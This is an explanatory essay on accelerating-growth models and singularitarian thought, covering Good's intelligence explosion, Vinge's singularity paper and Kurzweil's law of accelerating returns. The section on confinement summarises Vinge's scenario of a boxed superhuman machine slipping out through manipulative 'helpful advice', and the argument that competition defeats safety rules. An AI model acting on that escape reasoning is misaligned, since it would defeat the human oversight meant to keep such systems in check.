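# Accelerationist and singularitarian views of technological progress and human agency

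## What it means to say that technological change is accelerating

People who say that technological change is accelerating mean that the rate of progress is itself rising, so that each decade's gains are larger than the last decade's. They usually expect this to continue. Company leaders, governments and futurists now make versions of this claim, most often about artificial intelligence. Some expect a constant percentage gain every year, others think the percentage itself is rising, and a few have drawn curves that reach infinity in a particular year. They disagree just as much about whether people can do anything about the acceleration.

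### The shapes of growth

Take any quantity that measures technology or its results, such as computing power, economic output or the number of people alive, and call it W. Many models of growth come down to one equation:

dW/dt = aW^φ

The left side is the speed at which W is rising at a given moment. The constant a sets the overall pace, and the exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the current size of W affects its further growth. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists like this form because changing one number produces several kinds of growth.

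With φ = 0, W rises by the same amount every year, which is linear growth. With φ between 0 and 1, the yearly increase gets larger but the percentage growth rate falls. With φ = 1, the percentage growth rate and the doubling time stay constant, which is exponential growth. With φ above 1, the percentage growth rate rises as W rises, and the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. The curve is then a hyperbola, and the date at which it reaches infinity is a finite-time singularity.

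Suppose W starts at 1, with a = 0.1 and φ = 1.5. Then W = 1/(1 − 0.05t)², where t is the number of years elapsed. The bracket reaches zero at t = 20, so W becomes infinite after 20 years. The first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1, and the third 2.9. Each row below starts at 1 and initially grows at 10% a year, and only φ differs.

| φ | After 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
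| 0 (linear) | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 1.5 (hyperbolic) | 4.0 | 400 | infinite |

Double exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, is faster than exponential growth but slower than hyperbolic growth. Doubling times keep shrinking, but W stays finite at every date. Ord obtains this curve by replacing W^φ with W log W, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil claims to see it in the long-run record of technology. Only a narrow range of models produces growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. Ord argues that such growth is much more likely in practice than this suggests, because real feedback runs in cycles in which engineers build a tool and use it to design a better one. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, so W stays finite however large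 the improvement per cycle. Truly hyperbolic growth would need cycle times to shrink towards zero, which does not happen in chip factories. Ord doubts that anyone who works with hyperbolic models believes W would become infinite. The date at which a model predicts infinity is useful because the equation must have stopped describing the world by then.

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve, dW/dt = aW(1 − W/K), where K is the limit on W. While W is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when W is half of K, and then the curve flattens out. Data from the early part of an S-curve are therefore not enough to identify it as one. Similarly, Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can establish whether a process will run to a singularity. He gives the example of monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, which looks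 like the start of a hyperbola but also fits a curve that never reaches infinity.

Whether technological change is accelerating depends largely on how progress is measured. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while growth in total world output has sped up greatly over 10,000 years. Change can also be overwhelming without continuing to accelerate. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, each year would still bring a decade's worth of progress.

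The word "singularity" has two meanings here. In mathematics it is the point where a formula goes to infinity. A technological singularity is a predicted point past which progress is too fast or too strange for people to follow, usually because machines exceed human intelligence. Carrigan's *Accelerating into the singularity* quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who describes it as the end of human affairs as we understand them. Kurzweil expects a technological singularity but thinks a mathematical one unlikely.

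### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known attempt to fit a hyperbola to human history appeared in the journal *Science* in November 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t the calendar year. In the growth equation, φ is about 2, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the number of people added each year. The three researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, expected such a curve because people can cooperate. Biologists used S-curves to describe the growth of fruit fly populations in milk bottles, because crowded animals compete for food. But people, the researchers argued, can talk to one another and form coalitions until the whole species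 plays as one team against nature, so more people might mean better living conditions and faster growth.

The formula typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. Charlemagne could have used it to predict the critical date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. The fraction .87 corresponds to 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so the exact day was a joke. The conclusion that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death" was also partly a joke.

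The predicted date has now passed. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) reports that the formula gives around 50 billion people for 2023, when the actual population was 8.06 billion. The growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), but the population itself kept pace with the formula for longer. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming* (Willms) found it still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date, while *Another Doomsday* (IBTimes UK, 2026) has it starting to lag from about 1993. Either way, the population fell behind a generation after the growth rate peaked.

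Later researchers also fitted hyperbolas, but got different dates for the singularity. Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, fitted world output from the year 1 to 1973 with a curve that accounts for more than 99% of the variation and reaches infinity on 23 July 2005. Its φ is 1.5, as in the 20-year example. Johansen and Sornette (2000), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, put the singularity for both population and the economy at 2052, give or take ten years. Roodman used output since 10,000 BCE, allowed for random shocks, and got 2047. He also found that growth since 1990 had been slower than the model predicted.

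Korotayev and Malkov take their explanation of the curve from the economist Michael Kremer. Better technology feeds more people, and more people include more inventors. A population ten times larger implies technology about ten times better and ten times as many people improving it, so the yearly gain is a hundred times larger. The curve fit well while this feedback held, as it did for most of history. It failed because women had fewer children as countries grew richer, and better technology stopped leading to more people. Two thousand years of population totals could not have shown that this was about to happen, so it is worth asking what drives any fitted curve. Yakovenko's replacement curve predicts a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030, but that peak comes from a mathematical device, borrowed from quantum physics, that keeps the curve from reaching infinity, and not from a study of births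 and deaths.

The subtitle of von Foerster and colleagues' paper made the crush conditional on growth continuing as before. To prevent it, they proposed a "peoplo-stat" that would regulate births as a thermostat regulates heat, cutting the birth rate to about half. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, reads the paper as a deadpan case for deliberate self-regulation, and notes that it left open whether this meant birth control or coercion. The birth rate today is slightly under half its 1960 level, close to what the paper proposed, though no worldwide system of regulation caused the decline.

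Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where they argued over whether warnings help. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* recounts cases where they did, such as the alarm over the ozone layer, which led governments to curb the pollution damaging it. It also describes a worry that frightening predictions about AI advertise the technology's power and so attract more money and rivals.

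### Determinism, agency and inevitability

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Its classic statement is Karl Marx's claim that the hand-mill gives you a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill one with industrial capitalists, which Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History*, takes as the start of the modern debate. Historians distinguish hard determinism, in which technology itself has the power to change society and its consequences follow once it arrives, from soft determinism. The soft version, as Conley summarises it in *Technological Determinism*, treats technology as one of many interacting social, economic and political forces, which leaves people more room to act. Voluntarism, at the opposite extreme from hard determinism, is described in Aberystwyth University's guide to the subject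 as the belief that people can always choose deliberately and control change. The dispute is over human agency, meaning the power of people, alone or through institutions, to change which technologies arrive, when and in what form.

Many public figures talk like technological determinists, though few call themselves that. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History* (2026) criticizes the American senator Bernie Sanders for speaking of AI as an outside force to which people must adapt. The criticism is only partly fair. Sanders does take the arrival of AI more or less for granted, but he is at most a soft determinist, since he calls its effects on workers avoidable and proposes a 32-hour week without loss of pay.

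Calling a technology inevitable can mean at least four things: that it will come at all, that it will come at a certain time, that it will take a certain form, or that a certain party will make it. The atomic bomb shows that some of these claims can hold while others fail. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, mostly the work of the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly near and could lead to bombs of a new type. Somebody would presumably have achieved the chain reaction sooner or later, because physics allowed it, but the timing depended heavily on the resources that Roosevelt then committed. The form was open as well, since the letter also described uranium as a new source of energy. German work had raised the fear that Germany would build the bomb, but Germany never mounted a sustained effort, and the United States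 built it.

People who believe that a technology is coming can respond in five ways. They can adapt to it, as Sanders proposes to do with a shorter working week. They can hasten it, as Roosevelt did. They can steer it, for instance through differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. They can slow it with measures such as those Ord mentions, monthly speed limits on gains in AI capability and compulsory pauses at set levels. Or they can refuse it, as activists in the 1970s tried to do by campaigning for a ban on nuclear power.

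Each kind of inevitability, if true, rules out some of the choices people might make about a technology. If it is certain to arrive somewhere, a worldwide refusal will fail, though one country might still keep it out. If its date is fixed, people can neither hasten nor slow it, and if its form is fixed, they cannot steer it. Only someone who holds that arrival, date and form are all settled has good grounds for saying that people can only adapt. The common argument that a rival will build a technology if we do not is weaker than it sounds, because it treats the arrival as certain but assumes that who builds it is still undecided.

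Four groups make most of these claims. Singularitarians expect a technological singularity and think people should act to bring it about well. Accelerationists hold that technological or capitalist change should go faster and that restraint is a mistake. Their best-known recent branch, effective accelerationism or e/acc, began online in 2022 and favours both AI and markets. Company leaders forecast ever more capable machines while selling them and raising money to build them. Governments, especially those of the United States and China, tend to describe technology as a contest with a winner. The groups overlap, and a single speech can borrow ideas from several.

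The same three questions apply to each. How fast does the speaker think technology is changing, and on which curve? Does the speaker think this change is unavoidable, and in which of the four senses? What is left for people to decide if the speaker is right?

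## I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and the first singularitarians

The idea of a technological singularity goes back to *John von Neumann* (1958), Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend the mathematician, who died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. He summarised the conversation without quoting von Neumann or giving a date, and he told a correspondent that he had written the draft in haste, so the word "singularity" may be his own rather than von Neumann's. In mathematics, a function behaves so erratically near an essential singularity that it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. If either man meant the term strictly, he was talking about unpredictability rather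 than a curve that reaches infinity.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the paper that made the word famous, Vernor Vinge (1993) thinks von Neumann had normal progress in mind, not the creation of superhuman minds. Von Neumann's own writing supports this. In *Can we survive technology?*, von Neumann (1955) wrote that technology was still accelerating, but that the danger came from the finite size of the earth. Human reactions and habits fix how long most activities take, so faster technology had mainly let people act over larger areas, and weapons and aircraft had almost reached the limits of the earth's size. He expected the crisis to deepen before 1980 and thought nobody could say how it would end. In his account people still set the pace, whereas I. J. Good's idea was to take them out of the process.

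### Good's intelligence explosion

Good was a British statistician who had worked with the computing pioneer Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. Turing had already predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip us and that we should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, records. Good supplied a mechanism. In a report for IBM, Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, pointed out that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The version everyone quotes comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs roughly as follows:

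1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

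The argument relies on the fact that people built the first machine. If it is a better designer than they are, it ought to be able to build something better than itself. David Chalmers took Good's passage as the starting point for his philosophical analysis in *The Singularity*.

The argument does not establish that anybody will build the first machine, but Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen in the twentieth century. Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had guessed 1978. He reasoned that the main difficulty was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Reaching a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, but reaching the baby Newton's and beyond would add only a small percentage to that. Engineers could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design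 a larger and cheaper one. Both 1978 and the end of the century passed without an ultraintelligent machine.

As James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, most retellings drop the condition at the end. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, stops its quotation just before "provided". The condition matters because people could rely on a machine's instructions for controlling it only if it already had the aim of helping them, so the hardest part of the control problem has to be solved before the machine can solve the rest. In 1959 Good had written that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He did not explain how, yet his 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival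 depends on building the machine early.

### Does each improvement make the next one harder?

Step 4 depends on a premise that Good left unstated. A better machine is a better designer, but the next improvement may also be harder to find, so the argument requires ability to rise faster than difficulty. People often state the premise as "each improvement makes the next one no harder", which is stronger than necessary.

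Suppose that a machine needs one year to design a successor that is 10% better at design and works 10% faster. If this continues for fifty steps, the last machine will be 117 times better at design than the first. The result depends on how much harder each step is than the last.

| Each step is harder by | The 50th step takes | All 50 steps take |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 days | 11 years |
| 5% | 5 weeks | 20 years |
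| 10% | 1 year | 50 years |
| 20% | 71 years | 842 years |

If difficulty doesn't grow from step to step, the process reaches a finite-time singularity after 11 years. If it grows by 5% a step, that takes 22 years. At 10%, ability and difficulty rise together and growth is exponential. At 20%, machines still design better machines, as Good said, but there is no explosion. His definition of ultraintelligence is compatible with all four cases. He defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, which does not require infinite growth.

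In the 1962 essay, Good considered reasons why progress might stall. There might be a "ceiling" on machine intelligence, which would leave us with machines that were superb at finding information but wrote uninspired poetry. A brain above a certain size might also be impossible to organise, just as some companies and countries are too large to run. An editor's note printed with the essay added that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. Good thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling, though he offered little evidence for this, and suggested that if there was one, specially bred human geniuses might remove it.

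Decades later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for clues in the evolution of the human brain and in how efficiently civilisation turns thought into progress, but still described the returns on reinvested intelligence as an open problem. The 2026 dispute over slowing AI development is partly about how much AI now speeds up that development.

A different objection comes from the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who thinks it is a misconception to picture intelligence as a single scale, like loudness, on which machines climb past us. This seriously weakens the first step of Good's argument, which requires a machine better than people at everything. But a machine that beat people only at designing machines would be enough to start the process, though the machines it led to might be very good at that task and unremarkable at much else.

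### Vinge's four routes

Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, presented his paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He thought that Good had understood the runaway growth of machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he thought, we would only get more new technology than we would ever properly absorb.

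Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large computer networks and their users might wake up as a single mind, people might become so closely connected to computers that they counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. Since the first three depend on computer hardware, he extrapolated its steady improvement and wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. He gave specific years because AI enthusiasts had been promising results "in thirty years" for three decades.

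Vinge expected the changes that followed the creation of superhuman minds to be very fast. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected superhuman minds to make a similar jump and then create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter time scale. He called this an "exponential runaway", though growth whose steps keep getting shorter is faster than exponential. He thought the changes might take a month or two, or a day or two, and that the event that set them off might surprise even the researchers responsible.

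Unlike many forecasters, Vinge described what the world would look like if he was wrong. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that machines could not think as people do, and the brain might also be far more powerful than it seemed. At a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines, a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and most expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. But if single neurons do much more computing than people generally believed, the gap might be a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design. People would enjoy a golden age, and progress would end. The leveling off did not happen, because total computing power kept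 growing even after processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, mainly because of heat.

### Confinement, rules and bans

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results safely. In reply, Vinge compared such a machine to a person locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Each week for the masters would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to think, and sooner or later the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to allow an escape. The argument is strongest if the owners act on the machine's advice, but if they never did, they would have little reason to build it. Vinge called greater speed alone "weak superhumanity". A dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years would still not reach a human insight, and a strongly superhuman mind might differ from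 ours as ours differs from the dog's.

Vinge objected to built-in rules, such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, because he thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and human competition would then favour the dangerous version. This argument depends on how much safety puts a machine at a disadvantage. If a reliable machine sold better than an unreliable one, competition would favour the safer machine.

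Vinge also relied on competition to argue that the Singularity is inevitable. If it can happen, he wrote, it will, even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that laws or customs against it only ensure that someone else gets it first. This argument is reasonable when one country bans something alone. It is weaker against a ban that all the major powers want and can verify, which Vinge assumed would fail. He also did not consider the value of delay. Someone else may well get there first, but they might take twenty years longer, and people could do a lot with that time.

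Good came to agree with him. In 1962 he had hoped for a single great machine under United Nations control, and joked that rival American and Soviet machines would meet at a summit and decide to merge. Barrat obtained a copy of notes that Good wrote for an award in 1998 but never read aloud, and reports that Good now suspected the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should be "extinction". Good thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

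### "We are the initiators"

Vinge argued that nobody can prevent the Singularity, but he added that humans are "the initiators". He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, and that people are free to set initial conditions that make events less hostile to them. He admitted that the right nudge might not be clear.

The two claims are compatible, because the first is about whether superhuman intelligence arrives and the second is about the form it takes. But Vinge's argument for the first also limits the second. If competition defeats bans, and defeats safety rules that make a machine less capable, it will also defeat any other nudge that puts the machine's maker at a disadvantage, leaving only nudges whose benefits to the maker offset their drawbacks.

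Vinge wanted researchers to take seriously what he called intelligence amplification, making people cleverer by connecting them better to computers and to one another. He suggested teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, software that helped groups think together, and more attention to the Internet, whose power he thought people greatly underestimated. Much of this was already happening because it was profitable. He thought it would also let people take part in whatever came next, and that it might be easier than building a mind from nothing.

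Even so, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, conceded that he had hoped to find clearly safer approaches but had not. He wrote that amplifying individuals' intelligence would create "a rather sinister elite", and that people have evolved habits of deadly competition over millions of years, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. He thought people could choose among the profitable routes to the Singularity, but he could not tell them which one to choose.

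### From believers to activists

Mark Plus, who belonged to the extropians, a group of technological optimists with libertarian leanings, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes the concept of a Singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) deliberately redefined a singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence by technology and who works to that end. Waiting to help if an opportunity came up had some value, but a full singularitarian would plan and create opportunities.

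Two of his other requirements also concern human agency. Singularitarians had to see the Singularity as a natural event that people would bring about using technology, not as a prophecy or as destiny, which he described as something that will happen whatever we do. They also had to want a Singularity for everyone. A person who hoped to upload her own mind first and leave humanity behind did not qualify.

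Yudkowsky nevertheless thought it inevitable that someone would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and wrote, "We can only choose which will come first." He feared that nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms, would lead to a very short planetary war, so he wanted AI to arrive first. Delay would also mean more deaths, since 150,000 people die every day.

This looks like differential technological development, but he accepted only the half that speeds technologies up. He opposed slowing nanotechnology because he thought a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states or terrorists, other futurists would retaliate against AI, and public fear of one technology would spread to the rest. The first reason is Vinge's argument. The last concerns protecting his own project and would apply however dangerous nanotechnology was. He did favour stopping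 the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as with nuclear weapons, so he evidently thought some restraint could work.

The movement briefly had a schedule. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) set out the technologies and actions required, and Yudkowsky announced it on a mailing list with a target date of 2010, assuming that work started soon. Vinge had based his dates on a hardware trend, whereas Yudkowsky's date was a project deadline, which the project missed. In July 2000 Yudkowsky and others founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI, and much of the plan became obsolete.

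He soon became less eager to hurry. He had been sure that a superintelligent mind would also be highly ethical, but within eight months he began to worry that intelligence would not bring benevolence, and he turned to the problem of building "friendly" AI. This made Good's docility condition a research programme. The Singularity Institute later said that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur, and that it suspected AI needed new insights in software that faster hardware would not supply. It also did not forecast whether things would go well or badly, since intervening would be pointless if the outcome were already settled.

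### Three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky was complaining that people had mashed several ideas together under one word. In an essay that MIRI (2007) published on its blog, he separated three schools of thought:

- **Accelerating change**, which he associated with Ray Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself. In its strong form it follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which we can predict when new technologies will arrive.
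- **The event horizon**, Vinge's school, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than we expect. The strong form makes that future absolutely unpredictable, since anyone who could tell where the chess computer Deep Blue would move would have to play as well as it does.
- **The intelligence explosion**, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself, holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. In the strong form each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until machines reach superintelligence.

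The modest versions support one another, but the strong ones conflict. Someone who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that we can predict what happens after that point and that the new minds will not speed up the trend. An intelligence explosion would break the smooth curve. It also does not need such a curve beforehand, because a sudden insight in a period of slow progress could start one. And technology could accelerate smoothly for a century, through larger markets and more scientists, without any machine designing a better machine.

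Vinge fits his own school only loosely. He dated the Singularity by extending a smooth hardware trend, and he predicted that superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows. Even in the Deep Blue example, a weak player who cannot guess the computer's next move can still predict that it will win.

The difference affects how much any one group can decide. If progress follows a smooth curve driven by thousands of companies and laboratories, no single project matters much, and society has time to notice and correct mistakes. In an intelligence explosion, the aims that a few designers give the first machine could settle the outcome, and there might be no second attempt.

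## Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The idea that technology as a whole follows a smooth, predictable curve is largely the work of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, born in 1948, who built early machines for reading print and recognising speech. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that forecasters go wrong by assuming that technology will keep advancing at its present pace. A short piece of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, so people extend the line from the few years of progress they have seen. In his view, they expect too much of the next few years, because they overlook the details that slow a project down, and far too little of the next fifty.

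### Feedback, money and S-curves

Kurzweil's law holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because it uses what it made at one stage to make the next. He counts technology as such a process, since engineers use current computers to design new ones, and he regards it as a continuation of biological evolution. As computing becomes cheaper and more useful, people also spend more on improving it, and he thinks this makes the growth rate itself increase.

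Kurzweil recognized that each method, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually stops improving. According to Kurzweil (2004), in *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, as one method gives way to another, research money moves to possible replacements, one of which is usually already in use in some niche. For example, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum, and by about 1960 transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Each new method starts its own S-curve, and together these successive curves form the long-run exponential.

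Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, covers only chips, the last of the chart's five technologies, which followed electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He estimated that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

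The feedback argument does not guarantee that a replacement will be ready in time. Passenger jets fly at about the speed they reached in the 1960s, since supersonic airliners never covered their costs. A passage quoted in *review of kurzweil the singularity is near* accuses Kurzweil of picking examples that suit him, and the reviewer fairly answers that the charge is not much use without specifics. Price records supply some specifics. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of a study of AI prices, DNA sequencing became 1.84 times cheaper each year between 2001 and 2025, faster than computing has over any long period. Lithium batteries became only 1.16 times cheaper each year, and American household electricity 1.05 times. All of these trends are exponential, but a rate of 5% a year does not lead to a singularity in anybody's lifetime. Kurzweil did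 say that his law shows up most precisely in information technologies, where it does fit best.

### The model and its slip

Kurzweil turned the law into a small model of computing. V is computing power per dollar, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. He assumed that power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

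V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Putting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is the growth equation with φ = 1, so W grows exponentially, and so does V. To get faster growth he added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially on its own account:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t) W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself grows exponentially. The solution is a true double exponential:

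W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) e^(c₄t)]

The 2001 essay gives a different solution, of the form (a^(bt))^(ct). This equals a^(bct²), so the exponent grows only as the square of time. When t is 10, (2^t)^t is 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, while the double exponential 2^(2^t) is 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309. Under the essay's solution, the growth rate rises by the same amount every year. If it is 30% in year 50 and 60% in year 100, it will be 120% in year 200, compared with 240% on a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the correct solution. The error did not affect his dated forecasts, which came from a formula that he fitted to the data separately.

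The feedback argument does not determine which curve to expect. Kurzweil called his assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = c₁W) conservative, because innovations usually multiply one another's effects. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, a note on Carnegie Mellon University's robotics site, considers the case where each addition to knowledge multiplies computing power, so that V = exp(W). If people add knowledge at a steady pace, W = t and computing power follows an ordinary Moore's law. But if computers do the research, dW/dt = exp(W), and computing power becomes infinite at a finite time. Kurzweil derived a similar result in his appendix but rejected it, because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the trend so far matched a double exponential. Those reasons are sensible, but they leave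 his forecast entirely dependent on how well the curve fits past data.

The fit conflicts with the model. In Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth century, the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year. His model makes the growth rate proportional to spending on computation, so spending should also have risen by 1.2% a year. He put that spending at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At that rate of increase, it would have been some $280 billion in 1900, when the industry consisted of a few makers of mechanical calculators and punched-card machines. Spending must have risen far faster than the growth rate did. The natural explanation is that each further improvement took more money than the last, which is also a problem for Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

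### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted claim is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He based it on the estimate that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If the rate starts at one year of progress per year, the total over a century is

(10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

He also wrote that the first 25 years of the century would bring 100 years of progress. The same calculation gives about 67 years of progress in that time and reaches 100 only around 2030. Both of his figures can be reproduced by counting every year of a decade at the rate reached by the decade's end. This gives 20,460 years of progress for the century and 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 for the first 25 years. Kurzweil also said that the acceleration was itself accelerating, which would raise the totals, so his premises do not rule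 out 20,000 years. The difference between the totals matters less than what a "year of progress" measures.

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, took progress to mean the advance of human knowledge, understanding or well-being. In *How Much Progress?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he pointed out that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, it grows by 7% a year, and the ten years from 1992 to 2002 would contain as much progress as the previous million years. Kurzweil's view partly answers this, because he thought the doubling used to take longer, which leaves more progress in the past. He put the whole twentieth century at about 25 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and everything before it at much less. But by those figures the 1990s still account for about a quarter of all human progress, and few people who compare that decade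 with the invention of farming, writing, vaccination and electric light would agree.

Kurzweil could reply that he was measuring the speed of computers and the time inventions take to spread, so the 20,000 years do not mean 20,000 years' worth of benefits. A later post on the CITP blog argues that computing has improved ten-billion-fold without making anyone ten billion times happier, because turning computing power into better health or other things people value has sharply diminishing returns. Each doubling of computing power might bring a steady, modest gain in health, so health would grow more like a savings account than like Moore's law.

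The historian Michael Bess erred in the opposite direction. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* starts from Kurzweil's remark that the twentieth century amounted to 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate, and that people would make the same progress in 14 years and then again in seven. Bess keeps halving the interval, so that after fifteen steps a century's worth of change takes about eight hours. But a rate that doubles every decade does not halve the interval each time. Later blocks of 20 years' progress take roughly five years, then three and a half, and the fifteenth takes about one year and is complete after 44 years. That pace is still extraordinary, though not absurd in the way Bess suggests. His broader point, that every real exponential process ends somehow, is stronger. A nuclear chain reaction, for example, doubles very fast until it uses up its fuel or blows it apart. Kurzweil agreed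 that matter and energy set a limit, but his models put it a couple of centuries away.

### Testing the computing forecast

Computing power per dollar is the part of the theory that people can check. Kurzweil's fitted formula is

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. It gives 2.5 billion for 2000 and about 10¹⁶ for 2023, and it implies that S should be growing about 2.2 times a year in 2026. In 2001 Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, working 200 times a second. He halved the estimate in 2005. On either figure, $1,000 was to buy the equivalent of one brain around 2023, and of all human brains together around 2049.

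The research group Epoch AI has estimated what buyers of AI chips got for their money in each quarter from 2023 to 2025. AI chips make a fair test, because Kurzweil's figures from 2000 on count the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he thought at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones, and AI chips specialise in them. The units need care. Epoch AI counts bit-operations, so that one operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. Dividing by 8 or 16, the usual sizes, gives calculations per second per $1,000:

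| | Kurzweil's formula | AI chips, 8-bit | AI chips, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 7 × 10¹³ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| End of 2025 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹³ |

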